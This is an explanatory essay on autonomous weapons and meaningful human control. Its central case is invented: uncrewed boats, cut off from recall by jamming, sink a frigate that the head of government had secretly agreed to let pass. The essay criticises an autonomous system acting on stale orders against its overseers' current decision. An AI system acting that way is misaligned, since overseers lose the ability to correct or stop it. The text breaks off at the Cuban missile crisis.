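# Political objectives and escalation control as reasons above commander's intent for autonomous weapons

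## What does it mean for an autonomous weapon to follow someone's reasons?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Its software compares what its sensors detect with a description of targets that people fixed beforehand. The person who launches it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A remotely piloted drone is different, even if its pilot sits on another continent, because the pilot can keep both the choice of target and the decision to fire.

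The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, has almost the same definition. Under it, a weapon counts as autonomous if it needs no further input to attack, even if an operator supervises it and can override it (DefenseScoop, 2023). A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives examples that are hard to classify. Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radar emitters by itself as early as the 1990s, arguably meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon. The Altius, a newer American drone, can run a whole mission alone, but its maker's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides on each attack. So whether a weapon is autonomous depends partly on its engineering and partly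 on what its users let it do. States have not agreed on a definition either. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November 2026, after more than a decade of talks in Geneva, they gave a group of experts two more years to draft an international instrument and left open whether it will be binding.

### War, policy and the chain of command

Armed forces divide their work in war into three levels. At the tactical level, units fight single engagements, such as one ship against another or a battalion at a bridge. At the operational level, a theatre command (the headquarters responsible for a region) arranges many engagements into a campaign. At the strategic level, the state decides how to use its armed forces as a whole for the purpose of the war. Vestner (2021), in *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*, places military strategy between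 the political and military realms, as the plan that connects a government's goal with the means its forces have.

The best-known statement of why political aims come first is in *On War*, the unfinished book by the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, published in 1832, the year after his death. He wrote that war is the continuation of policy by other means. It follows that the political aim should shape the fighting for as long as it lasts, and that the aim may change along the way. But he thought policy should influence the plan of the war, the campaign, and often the battle, not the posting of sentries or the sending out of patrols, so an autonomous weapon on patrol works at a level he left to soldiers.

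Political reasons here are the reasons that the people directing a war as a whole have for using, limiting, delaying or ending force. For example, a government may want to keep a third state out of the war, or leave its opponent a way to back down without humiliation.

A chain of people passes the government's purposes down to the patrol. Each commander issues an intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state, which subordinates follow when the plan no longer fits. Armies that practise mission command (in German, *Auftragstaktik*) rely heavily on intent. The superior gives the task and the purpose, and the subordinate works out the method. Vestner credits the idea to Clausewitz, though historians more often connect it with the Prussian army under Helmuth von Moltke, a generation later. It works because a lieutenant who is sent to a bridge and finds it already blown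 up can ask what the bridge was for. Rules of engagement, the orders that set when, where, against whom and how force may be used, carry legal, military and political limits down the same chain.

Vestner doubts that formal orders will matter much for AI systems. He expects developers and operators to set objectives and constraints in software instead, and to add input during the mission. He also expects AI systems to be most useful to armed forces when they have wide discretion, like that of a trusted subordinate under mission command. With that much discretion, it matters a great deal whether anything in the machine, or around it, serves the same purpose as the lieutenant's question.

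Political leaders want restraint in large part to control escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. Accidental escalation comes from an act that the state did not intend, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised attack. Inadvertent escalation comes from a deliberate act that the state did not expect its opponent to see as escalatory. For example, an air force might bomb a radar station without knowing that it also serves the opponent's nuclear forces.

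Signalling means using words, deployments or limited force to tell an opponent what one will or will not do. A government can signal by moving warships closer or by leaving an obvious target alone. The signal works only if the opponent recognises that the act was deliberate.

### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control is the requirement that humans, not algorithms, remain in control of and responsible for decisions to use force. The phrase spread quickly among diplomats and campaigners, who had no detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

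They first argue that a human presence is not enough. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in the process but controls very little of it. Pilots in ordinary air warfare can already be in a similar position. Umbrello (2021), in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, retells a case from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which a pilot attacks a military compound at night through cloud and heavy rain. Planners have chosen the target, lawyers have vetted it, and specialists have estimated the damage to civilians. The pilot flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the compound, releases it when the onboard computer suggests, and never sees what it hits. Umbrello argues that if anyone has meaningful control here, we should look for it in the whole organisation and not only in the cockpit.

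Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take their account of control from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that a person is morally responsible for an action only if that person has "guidance control" over it. This requires, first, that the process leading to the action be at least moderately responsive to reasons: given a strong reason to act otherwise, a person acting on that process would, in a good range of circumstances, recognise the reason and act differently. An agoraphobic who sees someone in need of help on the street may know that helping would be right but still be unable to step outside. Second, the process must be the person's own. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has adopted that method and cannot blame the coin afterwards, whereas a victim of brainwashing acts on a process that belongs to someone else.

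To carry reason-responsiveness over from minds to machines, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge (1981). Nozick held that a person S knows a proposition P when four things hold:

1. P is true.
2. S believes P.
3. If P were not true, S would not believe it.
4. If P were true, S would believe it.

The third condition matters most. Suppose a viewer watches Federer reach match point in a Wimbledon final and leaves the room. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster shows last year's final between the same players. The viewer comes back, sees Federer win, and switches off, thinking it was the live match. Federer later wins the real match. The viewer's belief that he won is true and reasonable, but it isn't knowledge, because the viewer would have held it even if Federer had lost. The fourth condition goes further than the second by requiring the belief to hold in nearby situations where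 P is still true but other details differ.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven replace the belief with a system's behaviour. In their account, a system tracks human reasons if its behaviour would change when the relevant reasons, or the facts that bear on them, changed. It has to respond to both. If there were children at the target, the system would have to detect them, and because the humans behind it have reason not to kill children, it would have to hold its fire. A weapon does not need a mind to do this. It follows a reason in the same modest sense that a column of mercury tracks the temperature of a room, by behaving differently when the reason is different. It does not have to be infallible either, so statistical systems can qualify, provided people set a sensible threshold for how reliably they must respond.

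Good results alone do not show that a weapon tracks its commander's reasons. An image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies seemed to work well until researchers found that it was relying on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf. Similarly, a weapon could have a long record of strikes that its commander approved of without tracking the commander's reasons, because it had never faced a situation in which those reasons and its own cues supported different decisions.

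The ownership half of guidance control becomes the tracing condition, which requires that one can trace an outcome to at least one human who understood the system and their own responsibility for it. The term "tracing" comes from cases like that of the drunk driver, who may be incapable of control at the moment of the crash but was capable of it when ordering the drinks. The same person must have both kinds of understanding. The condition therefore fails if the programmers know the weapon's limits but think only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do, even if everyone acts in good faith.

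It is fair to worry about how much a commander would have to understand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, of six matters a general should consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. These include its range and accuracy, its ability to comply with the law of war, the security of its software, the training of its operators and whether it can be switched off at once. None of the six concerns a strike's effect on the wider conflict. Yet the tracing condition requires an understanding of the system's possible effects in the world, and on a natural reading these include an opposing government's reaction.

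### From proximal to distal reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that their definition of tracking leaves open whose reasons a system must track. The reasons must be human, and the candidates include designers, programmers, legislators and policy-makers as well as the people who deploy the system. A weapon can therefore be under meaningful human control without tracking its operator's reasons in every circumstance, if it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of someone else in the chain. It can also be under such control and still do wrong. They describe a commander who, to gain an advantage, knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law of war. They count the tracking condition as met because the weapon does what the commander wants for the commander's reasons. Control of this kind is always control by someone in particular. Who that is depends on whose reasons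 count as relevant, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

In US policy, the "someone" sits below the political level. The Department of Defense requires that autonomous weapons let "commanders and operators" exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. That phrase does not include political leaders, although the same policy requires users to follow the applicable rules of engagement.

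*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) offers a way to order the candidates, using the example of cars that can switch between human and automatic driving. A car might steer right because the driver wants to leave the motorway, get home, and be in bed early so as to do well at work tomorrow. All of these reasons explain the same movement. Philosophers of action, among them Elizabeth Anscombe and Michael Bratman, had long sorted intentions by their distance from the act, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio turn this into a continuous scale. Proximal reasons, such as wanting to steer right or brake, are simple and close to the behaviour. Distal reasons are further from it and more complex, with the nearer ones as their parts. The driver's reasons usually fall towards the proximal end, and the government's towards the distal end, in the form of laws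 and regulations that constrain everyone else's plans.

Whether a reason is proximal depends only on its position relative to other reasons, so a Mars rover that obeys a steering command from Earth some fourteen minutes late is still responding to a very proximal reason. The term "operational" can mislead military readers. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio build partly on the work of the traffic psychologist John Michon, who uses it for the lowest level of driving, the handling of wheel and pedals, whereas in war the operational level is the middle one.

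They use the scale to re-examine a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot drove into a lorry. The car responded to the driver's proximal reason, which was to hand over the steering, but defeated his distal reason, which was to arrive alive. It did not detect the lorry, and it had no fallback for slowing down and stopping when he failed to respond to its warnings. They conclude that more human intervention does not always mean more control, and that better automation can sometimes increase control. Umbrello makes the same claim for weapons, but concedes that it is harder to sustain for ground systems whose surroundings keep changing.

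They suggest a rule that a car might follow. It would respond to a proximal reason only if that reason does not conflict with a more distal one, and among the reasons that pass this test, it would respond to the most proximal. In their example, a tired driver named John tries to accelerate past an accident, but the car takes control and pulls over because the law obliges him to help. They do not insist on this ranking, and a different policy could favour the driver.

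On this account, the "system" includes people, rules and roads as well as the machine, which answers the objection that no car can recognise and weigh reasons. For example, a separate lane for automated cars serves the state's concern for cyclists without any car having to recognise a bicycle.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio did not apply their scale to armies. Umbrello applied it to autonomous weapons, writing that their design must reflect the proximal and distal intentions of commanders and operators. He names the military and the state as possible controllers but does not assign ranks to places on the scale. The following placement, for an invented naval standoff, therefore extends the scale.

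| Typical holder | Example of a reason | Usual route to the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Search this stretch of water now and hit any attack boats | Launch, settings, abort command |
| Commander | Keep attack boats away from the convoy | Commander's intent, mission plan |
| Theatre command | Keep the strait open without moving forces from elsewhere | Campaign plan, allocation of weapons |
| Head of government | Keep the war limited and leave the opponent a way out | Political guidance, limits in the rules of engagement |

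With a remotely piloted drone, the top row would read "hit this boat". An autonomous weapon picks the boat itself, so no human needs to have that reason, and the nearest human reason is one step further back. The US military is already considering a shift of this sort. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes revised targeting guidance that discusses future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, though a Pentagon official maintained that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

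A reason's place on the scale depends only loosely on the rank of the person who holds it. An operator may care a great deal about keeping the war limited, and a president may pick a single target. As with the cars, the more complex, distal reasons influence behaviour only through the more proximal ones. A head of government's wish to leave the opponent a way out therefore has no effect at sea until somebody turns it into a boundary, a target list or an order to wait.

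The comparison with cars also fits poorly because a government's reasons in a crisis may be secret, half-formed, and different by the evening. Traffic law is public and changes slowly, so engineers can read it years before the car is on the road. Suppose the head of government decides tonight to open talks and wants no attacks while they last. If the weapons in the strait would attack tomorrow just as they would have without that decision, they do not track it, however well they track the operator's and commander's reasons.

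## Can a weapon obey its commander and still defeat its government's purpose?

In this invented case, two states, A and B, are fighting a limited war at sea over an island that B's troops hold. A's cabinet wants to cut the island off without attacking B's mainland or drawing in B's allies. The theatre commander draws a line across the approaches and releases twelve uncrewed boats, with orders to attack any of B's warships that cross it in the next three days. His intent is to stop B from supplying the island by sea, and to finish with the garrison isolated and A's ships intact.

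On the second day, B's leader privately tells A's head of government that B is ready to discuss leaving the island but must not look as if A had kept it away by force. He asks A to let one frigate cross the line, stay for an hour and withdraw. A's head of government agrees, and theatre command orders the boats to let the frigate through. But B's fleet, which doesn't know about the arrangement, is jamming the boats' link, and the order never arrives. The boats identify the frigate correctly and sink it. B's government assumes that A set a trap, and the talks never begin.

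Nothing malfunctioned, and the boats hit the right ship without harming civilians. In war, an enemy warship is a lawful target until it surrenders or can no longer fight. A formal safe conduct might have legally protected the frigate, so this example assumes that the two leaders had only an informal understanding. The attack was also what the commander had released the boats to do, but it destroyed the thing his head of government most wanted that day.

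US policy has no obvious name for this failure. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, defines an "unintended engagement" as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. When the commander released the boats, he intended them to attack frigates that crossed the line. He had changed his mind by the time of the sinking, so the definition could be stretched to cover it. But secrecy could easily have kept him from hearing of the deal, and then the definition would not have covered the sinking, because he would still have wanted the ship sunk.

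The directive also requires a weapon to break off or get further input from an operator if it cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. The boats were within all of their limits, so this rule would not have stopped them. Scharre (2023) notes that the geographic limit is new in the 2023 version, and that the wording allows other operational constraints. A political constraint could in principle be one of them, but someone would still have to translate it into a condition that a boat can check.

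### Changing one thing at a time

We can find out which reasons the boats track by changing one detail of the story at a time and asking whether the boats would act differently.

If a ferry had crossed the line instead of the frigate, the boats would have held their fire. A neutral country's frigate would have been a harder test. Sparrow and Lucas (2016), in *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, point out that a ship's guns and tonnage may not reveal whose it is, and that a weapon might have to infer this from the ship's past movements and present behaviour. If the boats can do this too, they track the operator's reason, which is to hit B's warships and nothing else.

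If the commander had drawn the line closer to the island, beyond the point that the frigate reached, he would have given the boats different settings and they would have left the ship alone. So the boats track his plan, but only as it stood when he released them. If he had moved the line on the second day, the jamming would also have kept the new position from reaching them.

Finally, the cabinet's decision made no difference to what the boats did. They sank the frigate after the head of government agreed to B's request, but they would also have sunk it if she had refused.

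| What changes | Before release | After release, with the link jammed |
|---|---|---|
| The ship is a ferry | Boats hold fire | Boats hold fire |
| The commander moves the line | Boats hold fire | Boats attack |
| The head of government lets one frigate pass | Boats hold fire only if someone turns this into an order they can apply | Boats attack |

The boats' sensors collect facts about the target for as long as the boats are at sea, but human reasons, including the commander's, reach the boats only through orders. The commander is still better placed than the cabinet, because he chose a task and a period for which he expected his plan to hold. The head of government's decision depended on what B offered, which could change within an hour, and it had to pass through more people to reach the boats.

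The frigate would have survived if the link had worked, but the boats and link together still do not track the cabinet's decisions reliably enough for war, because enemies jam links on purpose. The Department of Defense lists jamming among the causes of weapon failure, and it requires enough testing to give confidence that weapons will work against adversaries who take realistic countermeasures.

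In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human command", under which a machine acts by itself within the bounds of a commander's intent, because enemies can cut a continuous link. This would keep the boats useful under jamming, but they would depend most on their original orders just when the cabinet could not amend them.

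### Omission, staleness and aggregation

The sinking of the frigate is an example of staleness, because the political reason changed after release and the boats kept acting on the old one.

Commanders write down their intent partly because they expect to lose contact with their subordinates. The Marine Corps Association's *The Decline of the Mission/The Rise of Intent* explains that contact may break completely once an order is issued, so the order has to tell subordinates enough to carry on alone. Written intent works well when the plan fails but its purpose still holds, as with the lieutenant at the blown-up bridge. Staleness is the reverse problem, in which the plan still works but its purpose has changed.

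How much this matters depends on how long the weapon operates after its release. Sparrow and Lucas consider a warship that surrenders just after a submarine fires a torpedo at it, and they call its destruction "a tragedy but not a crime". But if days rather than hours passed between a weapon's release and its attack, they think we might begin to doubt that the weapon was discriminating enough to be ethical. The delay matters in a similar way for political decisions, because a cabinet is unlikely to reverse itself while a torpedo is running but could do so several times in three days.

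Sparrow and Lucas give another example that is closer to the frigate. One side attacks a base full of enemy troops who pose no immediate threat, knowing that the enemy has signed a surrender that takes effect the next day. Sparrow and Lucas regard this as unethical because the deaths are out of proportion to anything the attack could achieve. The troops and the base look the same as they did the day before, so a weapon that only observed the base could not tell that the surrender had removed the reason for attacking them.

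Omission happens earlier, when a political reason exists before release but nobody puts it into the intent. For example, A's cabinet might have agreed at the outset that its forces should never sink a ship that is turning back, but the commander might never have heard about it. Hepworth and colleagues note that a commander's intent covers a purpose "narrowed to the mission at hand". The definition in the Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent Defined* requires the intent to state the desired end state of the commander's own force, the enemy force and the terrain. The intent may, but need not, cover the purpose of the operation and the enemy's intentions. The definition does not include the enemy's government.

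Dotterer complains in *Commander's Intent* that company commanders put so much in their statements of intent that their units do worse. He is probably right about companies, but a short statement has little room for politics. A cabinet also will not want hundreds of people to read which concessions it would accept. Human subordinates can partly make up for these omissions because they follow the news and have a rough idea of what their government wants, whereas the boats have only the information someone gave them.

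Aggregation is harder to spot because each decision looks fine on its own. Suppose there is no deal, and B sends nine warships across the line one by one over three nights. The boats sink eight. The orders permitted each attack, but the cabinet had imagined that B would lose one or two ships and then stop. Eight may be a third of B's navy, and B's government could reasonably conclude that A is trying to destroy the whole fleet.

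A legal review of each attack would not reveal this. As Sparrow and Lucas explain, the legal test of proportionality usually weighs the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack, and here there were no civilians. The boats also fail the counterfactual test, because they would have attacked the eighth ship the same way if it had been the first.

A simple cap is not enough to fix this. If each of the twelve boats is allowed to sink one ship, the group could sink twelve. A cap of two for the whole group requires the boats to share a count of the ships they have sunk, and jamming could prevent that. The commander could authorize only two boats to attack, once each, but the line would be weak if B sent all its ships at once.

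### Easy targets and political stakes

Several writers think the open sea is a good place for autonomous weapons. Sparrow and Lucas, who give the most detailed reasons, argue that there are fewer vessels at sea than people on land, and that radar and sonar are better at telling warships from civilian ships than land sensors are at telling fighters from bystanders. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute, says autonomous weapons do not pose the same risks to civilians in deserts, forests and most of the sea as they do in cities.

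The American Mind's *Machines Under Command* turns this into a rule, using three commands that air defence crews already know. Under "weapons hold", a unit fires only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets it has positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. The article proposes that the difficulty of telling targets apart should determine which of these commands an autonomous weapon may be given. In downtown Tehran, a human would have to authorise each attack. In a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait, where the article calls the problem "nearly trivial", weapons tight or even weapons free would be defensible.

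This is a good way to protect civilians, but how easily a ship can be recognised doesn't determine the political consequences of sinking it. Two frigates of the same class have the same outline, radar return and engine noise. If two heads of government have agreed in conversation that one of them may cross the line, better sensors would not reveal which one, and a weapon that was worse at recognising frigates might not even attack it.

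Warships are large, few in number and openly owned by a state, which makes them easy to recognise but also tends to raise the political stakes of attacking them. Sparrow and Lucas observe that an attacker usually can't target some of the people on board without risking the lives of all of them. The smallest attack available may therefore kill a hundred people or more and sink a ship that the opponent's public knows by name. Sinking certain warships can change the course of a war overnight, while mistakenly killing a civilian in a village, though a grave wrong, may not.

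The American Mind describes a harsher war, in which waiting would mean losing American ships and sailors to missiles that arrive too fast for human operators. A government fighting that war has fewer reasons for restraint that a weapon could undermine. In a limited war, commanders could still use the same three commands if they also considered the political consequences of a successful attack. Weapons hold could then make sense at sea even if weapons recognized targets perfectly, but it would again require a link over which someone can give the order.

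### Would better orders have saved the frigate?

A defender of mission command might say that the commander wrote his intent badly, because properly written intent contains the higher purposes. Military practice partly supports this. In the Marine Corps format, an order includes the intent of the next higher commander as well as the commander's own. The US Army's 1993 operations manual, which Dotterer quotes, required subordinates two levels below the issuing commander to understand the intent. According to the Marine Corps University's *The Cmdr's Intent*, intent also helps subordinates see the larger context of their actions. A better intent for the boats might have been to isolate the island while leaving B a way to withdraw.

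This would prevent many omissions, and it is a good reason to write better orders. But two levels fall well short of the head of government, who is separated from a boat by at least a defence ministry, a theatre command, a naval headquarters and an operator. Careful drafting also can't stop orders from going out of date, because Monday's order can't include a decision that the head of government makes on Tuesday.

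It is also unclear how a boat could act on an instruction to leave B a way to withdraw. Hepworth and colleagues want machines to work within a commander's intent, but they are cautious about how well machines can do it. In a comparison based on Bunker (2020), they answer "Yes and No" to whether commander's intent, shared understanding and disciplined initiative apply to machines. They answer "No" for mutual trust, and an unqualified "Yes" only for competence and the acceptance of risk. They think simple tasks translate fairly easily into orders for machines, while broad missions need much more context because they involve implied actions and dependencies. Keeping the war limited is a very broad mission, so by this reasoning it would need a great deal of context.

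Commanders could instead decide some cases in advance. Hepworth and colleagues describe a proposal by Devitt (2023) for advance control directives, modelled on the medical directives that patients write in case they become too ill to decide. A commander would specify the actions that a machine may take in a range of scenarios. A directive could tell the boats to spare any ship that has turned back. A and B could even have agreed on a signal for ships with permission to pass, similar to the "surrender beacon" that Sparrow and Lucas imagine warships carrying one day. These precautions are sensible, but they would not cover concessions that nobody foresaw, and the private channel was valuable because it produced such an offer.

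### Whose fault was it?

Another reply is that the boats carried out their orders, so any fault lies with the command. The American Mind argues that a commander who gives an autonomous weapon a weapons-free posture is responsible for the consequences, as with a human crew. Michael (2020), in *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, also wants the commander to remain the ultimate decision-maker. Hepworth and colleagues argue that there is always a chain of responsibility, because every deployment results from a series of human decisions.

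They may well be right about blame, but blame is a matter of tracing, and the boats failed at tracking. Even if the commander understood the boats perfectly and accepted full responsibility for them, they would still have sunk the frigate whatever the cabinet decided. Trabucco also separates the two. She agrees that clear responsibility is vital, but says that it matters after an attack, whereas meaningful control has to affect what the weapon does. Disciplining someone afterwards would not keep the frigate afloat or the talks under way, as the head of government wanted.

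It is also not obvious what the commander did wrong. He had authority for his order, chose a lawful target, and tried to call the boats off. The decision to release them for three days without a dependable way of reaching them looks more questionable. Someone may have neglected what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call a "meta-task responsibility", the duty of users to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do when the time comes. For instance, a pilot should find out before a flight, personally or through others, whether the aircraft's automatic systems would leave room to avoid a collision. By the same logic, whoever released the boats should have asked whether anyone could still stop them under jamming. They would have had to look at how the boats work to answer that, so the weapon's design still matters even if the command is to blame.

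### Mines, missiles and sailors

The hardest objection to answer is that the boats shouldn't be held to a standard that older weapons don't meet, because no weapon tracks cabinet decisions and soldiers often don't either. Deptula (2023) points out in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that armed forces have long relied on autonomy in torpedoes, homing missiles and loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target. The American CAPTOR, a moored mine that listens for submarines and launches a torpedo at them, has been in use since 1979. Sparrow and Lucas note that it has caused no significant international outcry.

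The reply is mostly right about missiles and torpedoes. These weapons cannot take politics into account, but they usually strike soon after someone decides to fire, so the decision has little time to become outdated. Even the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which according to Michael can find and attack enemy warships by their sensor profiles, cannot stay in the air for three days.

Mines are a better comparison because they can wait for much longer. But a moored mine stays where it is. If A had blocked the approaches with a minefield, its head of government could have given B a safe route around it. She cannot do that when twelve boats are roaming the area. States have also limited mines for similar reasons. International law prohibits drifting mines that do not disarm themselves within an hour, and it requires states to record where they lay mines so that they can clear them. People's acceptance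 of mines under these limits is not a strong argument for accepting roaming weapons without them.

Imagine a crewed patrol boat in the same place, with the same orders and a jammed radio. Its captain does not know about the deal, but she may notice that the frigate has come alone, slowly and in daylight, with its guns pointing away from her, which is not how a ship normally runs a blockade. She may doubt that her orders were meant for this, especially if she heard before sailing that talks were possible. She can also question the frigate by signal lamp, and its officers could reply that her own government is letting them through. She may not believe them, but she could follow the frigate, fire a warning shot, or send someone back to where the radio works. Each of these gives the head of government's decision another chance to reach her before she attacks.

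Many captains would open fire anyway, because the orders are clear, enemies do use tricks, and a frigate could easily sink a patrol boat. The uncrewed boats have one advantage, since nobody on board could die if they wait. Sparrow and Lucas suggest that uncrewed vessels might therefore have to take more precautions than crewed ones, perhaps even waiting for a human to authorise an attack. Deptula similarly notes that uninhabited aircraft can often stay over an area long enough to confirm a target before firing. Boats programmed to challenge and follow any warship that arrived slowly and alone might have done better than a frightened crew.

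But the programmers would have had to think of that beforehand. Sparrow and Lucas see a similar problem with requiring a weapon to consult a human supervisor whenever the risk of hitting an illegitimate target is too high. The weapon needs a working link and must assess that risk correctly, which may be no easier than identifying the target. The frigate matched its description perfectly, so this rule would not have made the boats consult anyone. A human captain can be certain that a ship is an enemy frigate and still wait because its behaviour seems strange.

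## How do political leaders put limits into military orders?

When Lyndon Johnson began the sustained bombing of North Vietnam in March 1965, he wanted to pressure Hanoi without bringing China into the war. China had entered the Korean War in 1950 as American-led forces neared its border, and Johnson feared a repeat. A pilot can't easily act on an instruction not to provoke China, so the limit reached pilots as a strip on a chart, 25 to 30 nautical miles deep along the Chinese border, where American aircraft did not normally attack.

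Several groups of people had to rewrite Johnson's wish before it became that strip. The process varies between governments, but a cabinet decision usually becomes a strategic directive, then rules of engagement and a commander's intent. With an autonomous weapon, somebody must also enter the result as settings.

### What each step keeps and loses

The full reason for a limit exists only in the cabinet discussion. Ministers can argue there over what would provoke China (bombs near its border, attacks on airfields, an invasion of the North) and how much military advantage they would give up to avoid it. Much of this is never written down, because ministers fear leaks and because people who disagree about the details can often agree on a vague sentence.

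In the strategic directive, the defence ministry or the chiefs of staff give the theatre commander an aim, forces and constraints. The directive keeps the government's aim and main prohibitions, but it usually omits how much each goal matters relative to the others. The commander therefore learns that the government wants to keep China out, but not what it would give up to do so. He can still ask the government about this, and a good commander will.

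Rules of engagement make the prohibition precise enough for a pilot to follow at 500 knots, but they usually leave out the reason for it. A pilot who sees a forbidden strip on a chart may guess that it has to do with China, but he can't tell from the chart what would make the strip unnecessary. A fixed line also reflects the underlying worry only roughly, since it forbids a harmless attack on a lorry 24 miles from the border but permits an alarming one at 31 miles.

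A commander's intent restores some purpose, though mainly that of the operation. Subordinates balance the reason it gives them to do more against the reasons the rules give them to do less. Many pilots would keep well clear of a forbidden strip because they know somebody important cares about it. A machine given an objective and a boundary may search for targets right up to the boundary, unless its designers also gave it a reason to stay away.

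A weapon's settings can include any limit that someone can express as a quantity or category the weapon can check. A machine can follow such limits more reliably than people, who don't always obey lines on charts. In August 1967, Chinese forces shot down two American naval aircraft that had strayed over the border. A weapon with sound navigation would have stayed out of the border strip more reliably than those crews did, but it would have continued to do so even if China had made peace with Washington or joined the war.

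### The instruments

Political leaders have a fairly small set of tools for writing limits into rules of engagement. The oldest is the forbidden area. In November 1950, Washington let General Douglas MacArthur bomb the bridges over the Yalu, the river between Korea and China, but only at the Korean end. The order turned a political distinction between the two countries into a geographic limit on bombing.

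Leaders can also forbid attacks on a target that the law would allow. In the spring of 1965, American reconnaissance aircraft photographed the first Soviet-made anti-aircraft missile sites under construction near Hanoi. The Johnson administration refused permission to bomb them, partly because the strikes might have killed Soviet technicians. In July, one of the new missiles brought down an American fighter.

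A middle course is to reserve release authority, so that a unit may attack only after a named higher level agrees. Washington reserved the decision to strike anywhere within 30 nautical miles of Hanoi. This method keeps more of the political reason for a limit intact than any other, because the people who hold that reason judge each case themselves. However, it is slow and needs a working communications link.

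The remaining rules concern what a unit may do when threatened. American standing rules permit a response to either a hostile act, which is an attack or other use of force, or hostile intent, which is the threat of imminent force. Commanders also keep a right and a duty to defend their units, which the rules for a particular mission do not take away. Most other countries have a similar principle, although they differ on when a threat counts as imminent.

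Almost every political limit on the use of force has an exception for self-defence. A government can forbid its ships to attack anyone and still end up in a battle because a captain thought an aircraft was about to fire. Governments accept this risk because sailors would otherwise have to wait until they were fired on before defending themselves.

Political limits also depend on what commanders may do by default. Under American standing rules, commanders may generally use any lawful weapon or tactic that a higher level has not restricted. In NATO operations, member governments authorise a list of rules, and commanders generally need one of these for any force beyond self-defence. If politicians forget to set a limit, a commander under the American rules can act without it, while a commander under the NATO rules has reason to ask first. An autonomous weapon can by default attack anything that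 fits the description of its targets, so a broad description may include things that nobody thought about.

### Too loose or too tight

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, described the basic difficulty in his article "Rules of Engagement" (1991). If the rules are too loose, a local commander can start or widen a fight the government doesn't want, but if they are too tight, the government's own forces may not be able to defend themselves. Leaders in a crisis want to avoid both dangers, and a change that reduces one tends to increase the other.

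In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship's captain had not treated the aircraft as a threat. The rules had allowed him to defend the ship, and the Navy's investigators blamed him and his officers. Still, the Navy afterwards stressed to captains that they did not have to wait to be fired on. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, during a skirmish with Iranian gunboats in the Gulf, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Captains who remembered the Stark had good reason to fire early, though one change of rules does not by itself explain the second disaster.

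A little decision theory shows where political judgment enters. Let *p* be the probability that an approaching contact is about to attack. Let *L* be the loss if the ship holds its fire and the attack comes, and *E* the cost, including the political cost, of firing at a contact that was not attacking. Leaving out all other costs, firing is better when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*E*, which is the same as

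*p* > *E* / (*E* + *L*).

If the loss (*L*) would be ten times as bad as the mistake (*E*), the ship should fire once *p* passes about 9 per cent. If the mistake would be ten times as bad as the loss, it should wait until *p* passes about 91 per cent. Sensors and training help the crew estimate *p*, and a captain knows *L* better than anyone. The government knows *E*, which can change overnight without anything looking different at sea. If *E* and *L* start out equal and the government then opens talks that make a mistaken shot four times as bad, the threshold rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

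Autonomous weapons ease this dilemma in one respect. When nobody is on board, *L* may be no more than the price of a boat, so leaders can accept much tighter rules. In June 2019 Iran shot down an uncrewed American surveillance aircraft, and President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due. He said the likely deaths would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. A right of self-defence copied from crewed ships would permit an uncrewed boat to kill people to save equipment. If the boat is guarding a crewed ship, however, the dilemma is no easier, because *L* then includes that ship's crew.

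### Cuba, October 1962

The best-known contest over who controls a naval operation took place during the Cuban missile crisis. On 22 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy announced that the US Navy would stop ships carrying offensive weapons to Cuba. He called this a quarantine because a blockade is traditionally an act of war. Besides keeping weapons out, Kennedy wanted to show resolve while leaving the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time and room to back down.

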